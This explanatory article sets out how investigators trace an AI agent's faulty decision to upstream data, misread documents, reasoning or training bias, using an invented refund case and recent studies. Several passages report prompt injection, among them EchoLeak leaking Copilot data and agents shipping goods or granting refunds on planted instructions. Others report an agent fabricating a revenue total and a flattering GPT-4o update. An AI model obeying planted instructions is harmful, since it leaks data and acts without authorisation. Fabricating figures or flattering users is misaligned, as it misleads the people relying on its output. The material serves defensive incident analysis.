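# Finding the source of an AI agent's faulty decision: training data, reasoning, retrieved documents or upstream inputs

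## What goes into an agent's decision and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as a database query or a payment, and carries them out through tools over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and plan shipments. When an agent does something harmful, the result alone rarely reveals the reason. A refund of the wrong size looks the same whether the agent miscounted or another company's database gave it the wrong date. Failure attribution, which some researchers prefer to call "root-cause analysis", means tracing such a result back to where the fault entered. Aviation and software engineering have long-established methods for this, but the field is new for agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating the work as a new research area, and much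 of the research is from 2026.

### How an agent reaches a decision

Part of the decision is settled before any customer writes in. A developer trains the model on a very large body of text and then adjusts it with feedback. People or other AI models rate its answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The same company or another one then builds the agent around the model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts: the model, instructions that set the agent's role and limits, memory, planning, tools, and protocols, which are standard formats for communicating with tools and other agents. The agent also has logs and controls, such as access limits and human approvals. The software that connects the parts, called the harness or scaffolding, assembles the text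 that the model receives and passes the model's output to the tools.

When a customer complains about a late parcel, the harness gives the model its instructions, the complaint and a list of available tools. The model writes a request for the order record, and the harness sends it to the order database and adds the response to the text. The model then looks up company policy, commonly through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The model writes out its reasoning in intermediate steps, then writes an action, such as an instruction to pay €24, which the harness executes. A run, also called a "trajectory" or "trace" in papers, is one attempt at a task, including every step the agent took and every response it received.

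An agent's context is all the text and data the model has when it decides. In *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), the state sₖ at step k comprises the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The agent draws an action aₖ from the model π, written aₖ ∼ π(· | sₖ), and the environment returns a result oₖ, which joins the history for the next step. A bad action can therefore come from the model, which was shaped by training, or from the state, which contains material from other systems, documents and the agent's own earlier steps. Because the model picks among possible continuations with some randomness, the same context can lead to a different action on another attempt, so a single run is weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves.

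### One wrong refund, four possible sources

In an invented example, an online shop lets an agent settle claims for late delivery. The shop's policy pays customers 10% of the price for each full week of delay, and the agent may halve a claim that it judges doubtful. A €240 order arrives 15 days late. That is two full weeks, so the customer should get 20%, or €48, but the agent pays €24.

The €24 is the symptom, the visible wrong output or action. The source is where the fault entered. A fault in the training data, the reasoning, the retrieved documents or the upstream inputs could produce this symptom even if everything else in the run worked properly.

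| Source | What happened | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream inputs | The carrier's feed dates the delivery five days early, so the order appears to be 10 days late | 1 week × 10% × €240 = €24 |
| Reading of retrieved documents | The agent has the correct policy but applies the 5% rate for marketplace sellers to an order from the shop itself | 2 weeks × 5% × €240 = €24 |
| Reasoning | The agent has the right dates and the right rate, and counts 15 days as one full week | 1 week × 10% × €240 = €24 |
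| Training data | The agent works out €48, then halves the claim as doubtful, which it does more often for customers with certain names | €48 ÷ 2 = €24 |

Upstream inputs are data that the agent receives from another system, such as a database, an interface, a sensor or another agent. They are the source of the fault when they are missing or wrong on arrival. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), an experiment on how agents recover from bad observations, distinguishes clean observations from stale ones, which carry information from an earlier state, and missing ones, whose content is gone. The experiment changes only the observation that the agent receives, not the environment. The carrier's feed in the example is similar, because the parcel arrived 15 days late whatever date the feed contained.

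Some upstream faults are silent failures, meaning they produce no error message. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes hits a request limit and gives generic advice instead. If the blocked lookup returns an empty list and no error, the run will look normal.

In a misreading, the needed document is correct and in the context, but the agent misunderstands it or applies it to the wrong case. The 5% rate, for example, is real but applies to other sellers' orders. *AgentRx* (2026) has a checklist for a similar category, the misinterpretation of tool output. Whoever labels the run has to establish that the relevant output had reached the agent by the failing step, that the agent drew a specific conclusion from it, and that this conclusion contradicts the output, omits a crucial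 part of it or gets a calculation wrong. This category is wider than misreading because it includes faulty arithmetic on figures that the agent read correctly.

Arithmetic of that kind is a reasoning error, meaning a conclusion or action that does not follow from inputs that were correct, sufficient and correctly read. This definition excludes upstream faults and misreadings. An invented figure is also a reasoning error because nothing in the context supports it, although *AgentRx* has a separate category for inventions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), by contrast, uses "reasoning" to cover missing information, misleading information and information that the agent overlooked. An investigator using that grouping could classify the carrier's wrong date as a reasoning failure and spend a week rewriting the agent's instructions.

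Learned bias is a systematic skew in a model's decisions that comes from its training data or the feedback used to train it. IMDA names vendor selection, grants and hiring as areas where biased actions can do harm. Feedback can also teach a bias that nobody wanted. Ezell and colleagues describe how an OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o overly flattering, and how OpenAI later suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

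A single run cannot show that an agent is biased. The shop allows the agent to halve doubtful claims, so one halved claim may be a defensible judgement. The bias exists only as a difference in how the agent treats groups of customers. To detect it, an investigator can run a paired test, giving the agent two cases that differ in one attribute, such as the customer's name, and comparing its decisions.

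### When a fault counts as the cause

A run can contain many mistakes, and researchers usually pick out the one that matters with a counterfactual test: a fault caused the outcome if correcting it would have changed the outcome. Zhang and colleagues state this formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave all earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. Call the result τₜ. If Z(τₜ) = 0, the action at step t was a decisive error. Where several steps pass the test, the earliest counts:

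t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

The step t* is the decisive step. Suppose the refund agent fetches the order at step 2 and the policy at step 3, counts the weeks at step 4, multiplies at step 5 and pays at step 6, and that it miscounts the weeks. Correcting the count yields €48, but so does correcting the result of the multiplication or overriding the payment. The decisive step is the earliest of these, step 4, where the miscount happened.

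*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the "final failure symptom", the mismatch that becomes observable when the run ends. Shah gives the example of a support agent that issues a refund because the incoming message included an instruction to ignore its rules. The call to the payment tool only carried out a decision made one step earlier.

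The test also rules out mistakes that did no harm, which are common. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counted 1,202 errors by agents working on OSWorld, a set of desktop-computer tasks, and found that the agents recovered from 659 (54.8%) without help. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the root cause as the first divergence from a correct execution. Taken literally, that definition could pick out a harmless mistake. For their labelled runs, they instead use the first *consequential* error, which comes closer to the decisive step.

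An agent's ability to recover from its own errors also makes it harder to confirm what caused a faulty decision. The direct way to confirm a cause is to replay the run from an earlier point with one thing changed. One successful replay proves little if the agent would have recovered anyway, so an investigator also needs placebo replays, which start from the same point with nothing changed.

As researchers usually write it, though, the definition can miss errors in the agent's inputs. Zhang and colleagues replace actions, and *ReCast* (2026) considers only the model's actions as possible causes. In the case of the carrier's wrong date, every action the agent took was right given what it had received. Either no step qualifies as the cause, or the blame falls on some step where a more suspicious agent might have asked the customer when the parcel arrived.

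To cover all four sources, an investigator has to test both the inputs and the model itself. Would the agent have paid €48 if the feed had shown the true date, or if the same claim had come under another name? Shah's software can replace a tool's result, edit the message history (for example, to reword an ambiguous policy), force a different action, or swap the model from a given step onward. These operations correspond fairly well to upstream inputs, misreadings, reasoning and training, respectively.

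### Borderline cases

Faults involving retrieved documents are easy to misclassify because a document is also data from another system. If the agent correctly read a false document, such as a policy page with the wrong rate on it, the fault is upstream. If the page was right but the agent used the wrong line, the agent misread it. If the needed page never reached the context, the fault is upstream when the search component failed to return it, but the agent made a reasoning error if it never asked for the page or asked for the wrong thing. Telling these cases apart can take work. The annotators who worked with Zhang and colleagues had to open the websites an agent had visited to see whether the information was missing there or the agent had failed to find it.

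Failed tool calls can be divided in a similar way. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) attribute the failure to the agent if it invented an incorrect argument for the call, and to its surroundings if the request was valid but the service was down. They count a failure as mixed if the service returned a garbled response and the agent didn't check it. They sorted 1,196 failures from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs, and found that 618 (51.7%) originated with the agent, 568 (47.5%) originated outside it, and ten (0.8%) were mixed.

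Those proportions may not hold for agents in general. People report visible failures, such as a crashed interface, more readily than hidden ones, such as a biased refund. Li and colleagues also split every report into single-fault episodes before labelling, which leaves little room for episodes with more than one fault. Their work does show that clear boundaries between categories make labelling more consistent. In a pilot, agreement on the labels was only about 0.3 to 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the rules were tightened, a second person independently labelled 150 of the failures, and agreement with the original labels for source reached 0.71.

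The source of a faulty decision depends on which agent is being investigated. IMDA gives the example of a hallucinated inventory figure that leads later steps to reorder too much or too little stock. If a separate stock-counting agent produced the figure, it was a reasoning error in that agent and a bad upstream input for the ordering agent. An investigation that stopped at the ordering agent would correctly identify the source as an upstream input but miss the error that needs repair, which is in the stock-counting agent.

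Deliberate tampering can enter through any input. An attacker may plant false examples in training data, corrupt the feedback, alter a database record, or write instructions into a web page or email that the agent will read (prompt injection). Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Public information still doesn't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the planted commands from the user's, or recognised them as planted and followed them anyway. Investigators classify tampering by the input the attacker used, as they would any other fault, but they also bring in the security team, because correcting one record doesn't stop the attacker from altering another.

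### Three groups of causes instead of four sources

Ezell and colleagues instead sort causes into three groups. System factors are the fixed properties of an agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment and include the task definition, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. "Cognitive" here refers to flaws that an observer can find in outputs and behaviour, and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

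Learned bias is a system factor, faulty upstream data is a contextual factor, and misreadings and reasoning errors are both cognitive. Tampering is a system factor when it poisons training or feedback data and a contextual factor when it takes the form of prompt injection. The scheme also covers faults outside the four sources, such as a badly written system prompt or scaffolding that cuts off error messages a programming agent needed to see. An investigator can treat these like upstream faults because they reach the model as wrong or missing input.

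A larger difference is that the three groups act in sequence. System factors predispose an agent to fail, contextual factors trigger the failure, and cognitive errors come last, closest to the harm. One incident can involve all three. Applying the 5% rate was an error of understanding, but a policy page with two rates side by side may have contributed, and so may a training process that never rewarded the model for checking which rule applies.

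That is more useful for drawing up a list of improvements than for finding the fault, because one can trace almost any failure of a model back to training somehow. Using the four sources, an analyst has to choose between them. Training data count as the source when decisions are systematically skewed across cases, while a one-off miscount is a reasoning error even if better training might have prevented it. Ezell and colleagues concede that their own categories overlap (a reward function is part of the system but also encodes the goal of the task) and advise analysts to choose whichever category points to a useful correction.

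### Repair and responsibility

Each possible cause of the €24 refund needs a different repair. If the carrier's feed was wrong, the carrier has to correct it and the shop has to recalculate every claim that relied on it. If the agent misread the policy, the policy may need a clearer layout or separate pages for separate sellers. A date calculator would prevent the agent from miscounting days. If the agent halved the refund because of a bias, the remedy is to remove its discretion or retrain the model, and to review past claims. If the shop installs the date calculator when the feed was at fault, the next customer will still get €24 because the calculator will use the wrong date.

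These repairs fall to different companies, and each has a reason to look for the fault elsewhere. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, illustrates this problem with three hypothetical scenarios. In one, a manufacturer's planning agent reads an external report containing hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night without authorisation. The model's developer says the model is normal, while the system's provider reports an unexpected command. The manufacturer never learns the cause and goes back to human-operated systems.

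In another scenario, a provider adapts a developer's model for a client by training it further on data from several sources, some of it mislabelled. The client's AI then makes wrong business decisions and damages a partner's trust. The developer says the original model had no issues, and the provider has no training logs to offer as evidence. In the remaining scenario, a call centre's agent answers customers from an FAQ database. An attacker plants an instruction in the database, the agent begins telling customers that all returns are free, and returns overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer says the model functioned normally, and the company that adapted it finds nothing abnormal in its training logs.

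Those assurances could all be honest. The call-centre fault entered through the database, so a check of the original model and its later training would find no fault in either. In the mislabelled-data case, the developer is right about its own model, and the fault lies one company further on. The AI Safety Institute pairs each scenario with a version in which detailed records let an automated monitor find and contain the fault. Those versions are also imaginary, so they don't show how well such a monitor would work.

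IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and advises them to settle obligations with outside suppliers by contract. On that view, the shop owes its customer another €24 in all four versions of the case. To recover the money from the carrier or demand a correction from the model's developer, the shop must show where the fault entered, and for that it needs a record of what the agent received and did.

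## Reconstructing the run and deciding where to look first

To find out why the shop's agent paid €24 instead of €48, an investigator has to establish what other systems sent the agent, what text reached the model, what the model wrote and what the harness did with that output. The current state of those systems is unreliable evidence, because by the time the customer complains, the carrier may have corrected the delivery date and the shop may have rewritten its policy page. Running the agent again may also produce a different answer.

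### The records and who holds them

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists data fields that companies should log when an AI system runs. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, wrote it for security teams, but most of the fields are just as useful when there is no attacker. The table matches the fields to the four sources. The developer is the company that trained the model, the provider built the agent around it, and the user is the organisation that put the agent to work, here the shop.

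| Record | CoSAI field | Source it helps to test | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tool responses | `tool_calls` | Upstream inputs | Provider; the other system's owner has the original data |
| Time of each request and response | `timestamp` | Upstream inputs, especially stale data | Provider and the owner of each connected system |
| Documents as delivered to the model | `retrieved_docs` | Reading of documents | Provider; the user has the official version |
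| Instructions and the customer's message | `prompt_text` | Reasoning | Provider and user |
| Reasoning text | `completion_text` | Reasoning | Provider, or only the developer if it withholds the text |
| Actions | `tool_calls` | All four, because they show the symptom | Provider; the user's own systems show the effect |
| Model name and version | `model_name/version` | Training data, by identifying the model to test | Provider and developer |
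| Training and feedback data | None | Training data | Developer, or a provider that trained the model further |

Contracts can change who holds which records. CoSAI also divides responsibilities differently. It counts both model developers and agent developers as "providers", and makes "consumers" (application developers and end organisations) responsible for managing prompts and context and for detecting incidents. Under that division, the shop itself should be able to produce the agent's instructions and context.

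Two of the fields need more detail than their short descriptions suggest. CoSAI describes `tool_calls` as a log of the tools an agent invokes. An entry showing that the agent queried the order database at 14:02 helps in finding a wrong date only if the log also includes the database's response. Similarly, `retrieved_docs` should contain the text the model received, not just a file name, because the shop may have edited the file since, or the harness may have cut off the second half of the page. CoSAI does ask for the logs of outside components, such as database queries, in its advice on forensics, and it also asks companies to keep the model's raw output.

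A shared identifier, `trace_id` in CoSAI's list, lets the investigator join these records into one timeline and follow a single value through it. In the refund case, the delivery date appears in the carrier's proof of delivery, the carrier feed's response, the text the harness gave the model, and the model's reasoning. If the proof and the feed show different dates, the fault is upstream. If the feed was right but the model received a different date, the harness altered it, which the investigator can also treat as an upstream fault. If the right date reached the model but its reasoning contains a different one, the agent made the mistake.

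Emergency measures can destroy this evidence. To contain an incident, CoSAI suggests steps such as resetting an agent's memory, purging conversation histories and quarantining data sources, but it advises making copies first. A shop that clears the agent's memory after the complaint may stop the bad refunds but lose the means of explaining them. Because storage is limited, CoSAI recommends deciding what to keep, and for how long, when the system is designed.

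### What partial records leave out

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much complete records help. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three systems. Two are teams of agents that handle general research tasks, and the third is a single agent that repairs software. A program placed between the agents and their models recorded every request and response. Three people experienced in debugging such systems then marked the responsible component and the decisive step in each run.

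The researchers next had an AI model, by default GPT-4o from 2024, look for the same component and step. With full records, it found the right component in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Missing inputs caused most of the drop in step accuracy, which fell to 19% when only the inputs to each step were removed and to 23% when only the description of the system and its settings was removed.

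Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative improvement in accuracy when the model had full records instead of outputs alone. The absolute gain was about 13 percentage points, and even with full records the model picked the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. Newer models may well do better, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of full records than for any particular level of accuracy.

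Outputs alone show the order of events, but not what each component received before it acted. Suppose the refund agent wrote "10 days late, so one full week". Without the input to that step, an investigator can't tell whether the feed supplied the 10 or the agent miscalculated it. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, which include outputs but not the corresponding inputs. They judged that at least 21% of those failures could not be reliably attributed from the outputs. In one case, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

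A record of the correct result also helps. When the researchers withheld the right answer or the outcome of the software tests, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 26%. In the refund example, the correct result was €48, and working that out requires knowing when the parcel actually arrived.

Early faults can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of the two agent teams, the model located the decisive step in 8% of runs when it was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last. The other two systems showed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's early planning mistakes often go unnoticed until later work fails. An investigator who reads backwards from the damage and stops at the first odd-looking step could miss the source.

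If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, TraceElephant's annotators blamed the missed check. That is sensible for deciding which component to improve, but it may not identify where the fault entered. If the shop had a second agent that verified refunds, annotators following this rule would blame the verifier for the €24 even though the carrier supplied the wrong date.

Full records also contain more private information. Chen and colleagues used public test tasks instead of real users' conversations, removed possible personal identifiers, and suggest redacting or hashing sensitive fields where necessary. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it can confirm that two copies of a policy page are identical without revealing what the page says. Deleting customers' names protects their privacy but makes it harder to review past refunds for bias, so a shop may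 want to keep the names separately, where fewer people can access them.

### The order of checks

The investigator can begin with the symptom and list every fact it depends on. The agent paid €24 because it multiplied €240 by 10% and by one week. It got one week from a delay of 10 days, and the 10 days from a delivery date in the carrier's feed. The facts to verify are therefore the price, the rate, the delivery date and the count of weeks. The checks then go from upstream data to documents, reasoning and finally training.

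**Upstream data** comes first because the investigator can check it against a record from outside the faulty system, without interpreting the agent's behaviour. For example, the investigator can compare the delivery date in a carrier's feed with a signed proof of delivery. A second copy of the feed wouldn't work, because it would contain the same error.

The investigator checks the **documents** next, comparing the page the model received with the policy in force on that day and with the rule the agent applied. This check relies on the upstream one, because the facts of the order determine which rule applies. If the order database wrongly listed the item as coming from a marketplace seller, the agent was right to apply the 5% rate, and the apparent misreading is an upstream fault.

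**Reasoning** can be judged only once the inputs are known. Given a delivery date that is five days early, an agent can reason correctly and still pay €24. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. In the first, an agent working at a computer terminal asks for a list of files, then for the name of the current folder, then for the terminal to print the word "test", and gets a blank response every time. A working terminal would have printed the word, so the fault is upstream. In the second, an agent saves a list of files to a text file. The terminal displays nothing, as it should, but the agent concludes that there are no files, which is a fault in its reasoning.

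**Training** comes last because a learned bias shows up only across many cases, so finding it takes more time and runs. Faults elsewhere can also look like bias. If the carrier's feed misdates deliveries in one district, customers there will get smaller refunds, and the agent may appear to discriminate against them. Checking the data first keeps the shop from retraining or replacing a model that treated everyone alike.

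This order is based on what each check depends on, not on an experiment comparing it with alternatives, and it doesn't imply that upstream faults are the most common. Some cases justify a different order. If a complaint is about unequal treatment, paired tests should start at once, alongside the other checks. If the records contain signs of tampering, the security team should be involved from the beginning. The remaining checks are still needed after one fault is found, because the same run may contain others.

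### Reasoning is not the default answer

A missing log entry can make an upstream fault look like a reasoning error, so finding nothing wrong with the data or the documents doesn't prove that the agent reasoned badly. To call something a reasoning error, the investigator should be able to point to a step, show that its inputs were correct and sufficient, and explain why the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In the refund case, that would mean showing that the model had the right dates, that the policy pays for each full week, that 15 days contain two full weeks, and that the agent counted one. The agent's written reasoning can help locate the step, although it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

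Some classification schemes make the shortcut easy to take. Wang and colleagues label their example cases by elimination. A case goes under "environment" if an action had no effect or the state of the page had changed, under "instruction" if the agent broke an explicit constraint, and under "false assumption" if the agent invented something. Only after ruling these out do they consider planning errors, forgetting, accumulated mistakes and memory limits. A case with an unnoticed upstream fault could easily end up in that last group.

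When the records aren't enough to identify the source of the faulty decision, "undetermined" is the accurate finding. The shop also learns from it which record to start keeping.

### How often each kind of fault occurs

Statistics on past failures are probably not a reliable shortcut for deciding where to look. Four studies have counted faults in fairly large samples, and their results differ widely.

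*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. The categories came from a close reading of about 150 runs. Expert annotators then tested them on a small sample of runs and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). An AI model did most of the labelling, and its agreement with experts was 0.77. The April 2025 version gives the share of each type of failure in a little over 200 runs. The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 runs.

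Wang and colleagues built HORIZON, a set of tasks that can be lengthened in controlled steps to see where agents fail. They ran agents 3,132 times on websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and had an AI model sort the 1,995 failures into seven categories. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that investigates computer outages, using three models. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) classified by hand a sample of 385 bug reports and code fixes from the 13,602 they collected across 40 GitHub projects.

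| Study | What it counted | Method | Main shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* | Failures in 200+ runs of multi-agent systems | Mostly an AI annotator, compared with experts | Specification and system design 41.8%; misalignment between agents 36.9%; verification 21.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,995 failed runs in four settings | AI judge, compared with a person on 40 runs | Planning errors: 36.7% (operating system), 74.9% (web), 79.3% (database), 94.9% (robot) |
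| Sebin and colleagues | 310 runs on computer outages | MAST categories, several per run | Actions that don't match the stated reasoning: 31% to 94%, depending on the model |
| Shah and colleagues | 385 reported software faults | Manual classification by two researchers | Mismatched data formats 28.0%; changes in outside software 21.9% |

The runs that Wang and colleagues collected make planning look like the main problem, whereas the bug reports point to faulty connections between programs. Much of the difference comes from what each study could observe. In the robot tasks, the researchers told the agent where every object was and which actions it could take, and the agent wrote a plan for a simulator to execute. There was little upstream data that could be wrong, so a planning share of 94.9% is unsurprising. That figure also comes from only 78 failed runs. In the operating-system tasks,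 where agents depended on the responses to their commands, planning's share was 36.7% and the environment's was 17.3%. In the web tasks, the environment's share was 11.3%.

Bug reports have the opposite slant. Like the GitHub failures that Li and colleagues sorted, they favour faults that are easy to notice. Only 24 of the faults that Shah and colleagues examined showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role, and they note that such behaviour often occurs without a crash. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, also reports that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. A refund of €24 would cause no crash or error message, and probably no bug report unless a customer checked the amount.

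The categories don't correspond to the four sources, even where the names are similar. Shah and colleagues put 86 faults under "Agent Reasoning & Control", but few are errors in an agent's own reasoning. Of the 86, 48 concern the connection to the model, such as a wrong address or an outdated request format. In one of these, the software looked for a configuration file in the wrong place. Most of the other 38 are defects in the code that schedules an agent's steps or stops it.

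HORIZON's "environment" category mixes sources in a different way. In one of its examples, the computer refuses a command for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if the command had worked. The agent received an accurate error message, so this is a misreading, not an upstream fault. MAST's groups also mix sources. MAST classes stopping too early as a verification failure, but an agent that does so may have reasoned badly or may have received a false report that the job was finished.

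The counts are therefore of little use for estimating the odds in a particular case, such as how likely it is that the carrier's feed was wrong. The shop's own past incidents would be a better guide, if someone investigated them properly. The counts can still show which kinds of fault are worth planning for. Mismatched data formats, for instance, were common enough in the bug reports to justify checking every value as it passes from one system to the next.

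### Errors that appear in successful runs

Most of these labels come from reading finished runs, which can show that an error occurred but not that it caused the failure. Successful runs can contain the same kinds of errors as failed ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that debate a question before answering it. They labelled 500 successful debates with the outcome hidden and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. Errors in using tools or evidence appeared in 39% of successful debates and 38% of failed ones.

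The failed debates differed in that the agents didn't recover from their errors. A wrong framing of the problem persisted through the discussion in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Reasoning errors were just as common when the group got the answer right, but an investigator who saw only the failures would find plenty of them and could easily blame them.

Sebin and colleagues found something similar with repeated steps, which appeared in more than 90% of the successful runs by Kimi-K2, one of the models they tested. Repetition can be useful in an outage investigation, because checking the same measurement again after a repair shows whether it worked. They sort failure types into "fatal" ones, which are strongly associated with failed runs, and ones from which agents can recover, but incorrect verification fits both groups. It was the clearest sign of failure in Gemini-3-Flash's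 runs, yet it also occurs in successful ones. Failed runs usually contained several types at once, from an average of 2.6 for Gemini-3-Flash to 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, so counting the types doesn't show which one was decisive.

People reading the same run also disagree about it. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds all chose the same faulty point in 74% of runs, and their agreement on the category of failure had a kappa of 0.62. Wang and colleagues' two experts reached 0.61 on 40 runs. Their AI judge agreed with one person at 0.84, but 40 runs spread over seven categories leave the rarer categories almost untested. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* acknowledges that different causes can also produce similar behaviour on the surface. It is best to treat a label as a suspicion and test it by changing the suspected cause and running the agent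 again.

None of the four studies has a category for learned bias. An annotator can't detect it from a single run and might well record a biased refund as a success. The studies' counts therefore don't measure how common learned bias is.

To allow a later check, the shop has to keep records of ordinary claims as well as disputed ones, along with the model version that handled each. Complaints alone would be a misleading sample, because some groups of customers may be less likely to complain, and customers who never learned that they were owed €48 have no reason to.

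## Checking the data that other systems supplied

The shop's refund agent cannot inspect the parcel and receives only a delivery date from the carrier's feed. The first step is to check whether each fact behind the decision was true when the agent received it.

Some faults are open errors, such as an "access denied" message from the other system or a timeout reported by the harness. Others are silent failures. Web services attach a status code to each response, and a silent failure typically carries 200, the code for success, so software that checks only the code will pass the faulty response on to the model.

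### How a bad input becomes a bad decision

| Fault | What the refund agent receives | How the refund can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or timeout | A notice that the carrier's feed is down | The agent guesses a delivery date |
| Empty result | No tracking events, marked as a success | The agent concludes that the parcel never arrived |
| Partial page | The first ten of 14 tracking events | The agent takes the tenth event as the delivery |
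| Stale value | An estimated date from before the delay | The agent calculates too short a delay |
| Ignored filter | Events for all the customer's parcels | The agent uses another parcel's date |
| Wrong unit | The price in cents, with no label: 24000 | The agent pays €4,800 instead of €48 |
| Another agent's false report | "Date confirmed", from an agent that never opened the proof of delivery | The agent stops looking for a better date |

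*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found two of these faults in a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size. Programs request data from it through an interface called an API. A request for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when it used the service's own codes, `vp` and `51,200`. With `vice_president` instead of `vp`, the count was zero, and an agent could easily report that there are none. With the range written as `51-200`, the count was 160,884, the same as with no range, because the service had dropped the size limit without warning. All these responses carried the code for success.

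Whether a service rejects a bad request or fails silently depends largely on how its owner publishes the rules. A rule can appear in the schema, a machine-readable description that software can enforce, or only in prose written for people. Li, Guo and colleagues sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 companies. All 111 requests that broke a schema rule produced an accurate error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a prose-only rule failed silently. Of 2,501 public API descriptions, 40.1% had at least one prose-only rule. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform carried the requests, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors. The result therefore supports checking requests against a schema, but it is much weaker evidence that vendors check requests carefully themselves.

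*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs, including databases of publications and proteins. Ten of them ignored at least one slightly misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Six of the 14 that could be tested for page size returned fewer records than requested, with no error.

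Partial pages did real damage in Song, Su and colleagues' *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs. The agents, built on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, handled airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer management and medical records. The study sorts failures into six types:

- The agent doesn't find the data it needs.
- It loses track of where it is, for example in a file system.
- It mishandles a tool's output.
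- It breaks a rule of the domain, such as an airline's policy on changes.
- It departs from the user's instructions.
- It runs out of turns or text allowance.

With GPT-4.1, 10 of the 11 medical failures were of the first type. Often the tool for fetching patient records had, by default, returned only part of the history, and the agent carried on as if the history were complete. These categories describe what the agent failed to do, so an investigator who relied on them could blame the agent for a limit that the tool never reported.

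Stale data can look just as ordinary. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists, among failures in production software, a tool that succeeds but returns an outdated copy of the data. False reports often start with a silent failure in another system. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received half the rows of a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000. The true figure was $48,750. A second agent that used this report to set a budget would be relying on a false figure, with nothing to show that half the rows were missing.

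### Three comparisons

For each fact, the investigator compares what was true, what the other system returned and what the agent did with it. In the refund case, the fact is how late the parcel was:

| True delay | Delay according to the feed | Delay the agent used | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | This input was sound |
| 15 days | 10 days | 10 days | Upstream fault |
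| 15 days | 15 days | 10 days | Misreading or reasoning error |
| 15 days | No date, only an error message | 10 days | Missing input, then an invented figure |

When an agent invents a figure after an open error, the shop has two things to repair, the feed and the agent.

The agent's request needs checking too, because a system can respond correctly to a wrong request. Li, Guo and colleagues gave 12 models tasks that required a search by department. The field's description gave only one of the 18 accepted terms as an example, and in all 88 attempts the models chose a term that returned nothing. When a field's description listed the accepted terms, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. The fault is the agent's if the documentation listed the right term and the agent used another, but upstream if the agent had no way to learn the term.

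A similar fault is harder to notice because the search still returns results. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts because the description listed only "used or new", even though the service also accepted a code for certified cars. The search returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind, and only a comparison with the user's original request would reveal the fault.

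Establishing what was true is the hardest part. A signed proof of delivery settles the parcel's date, but for many facts the only available source is the system under suspicion. The investigator can then ask it several related questions and see whether the answers fit together. Dip and colleagues do this with counts. Let N(S) be the number of a seller's orders, N(S ∧ L) the number that arrived late and N(S ∧ ¬L) the number that didn't. On a working system,

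N(S ∧ L) + N(S ∧ ¬L) = N(S)

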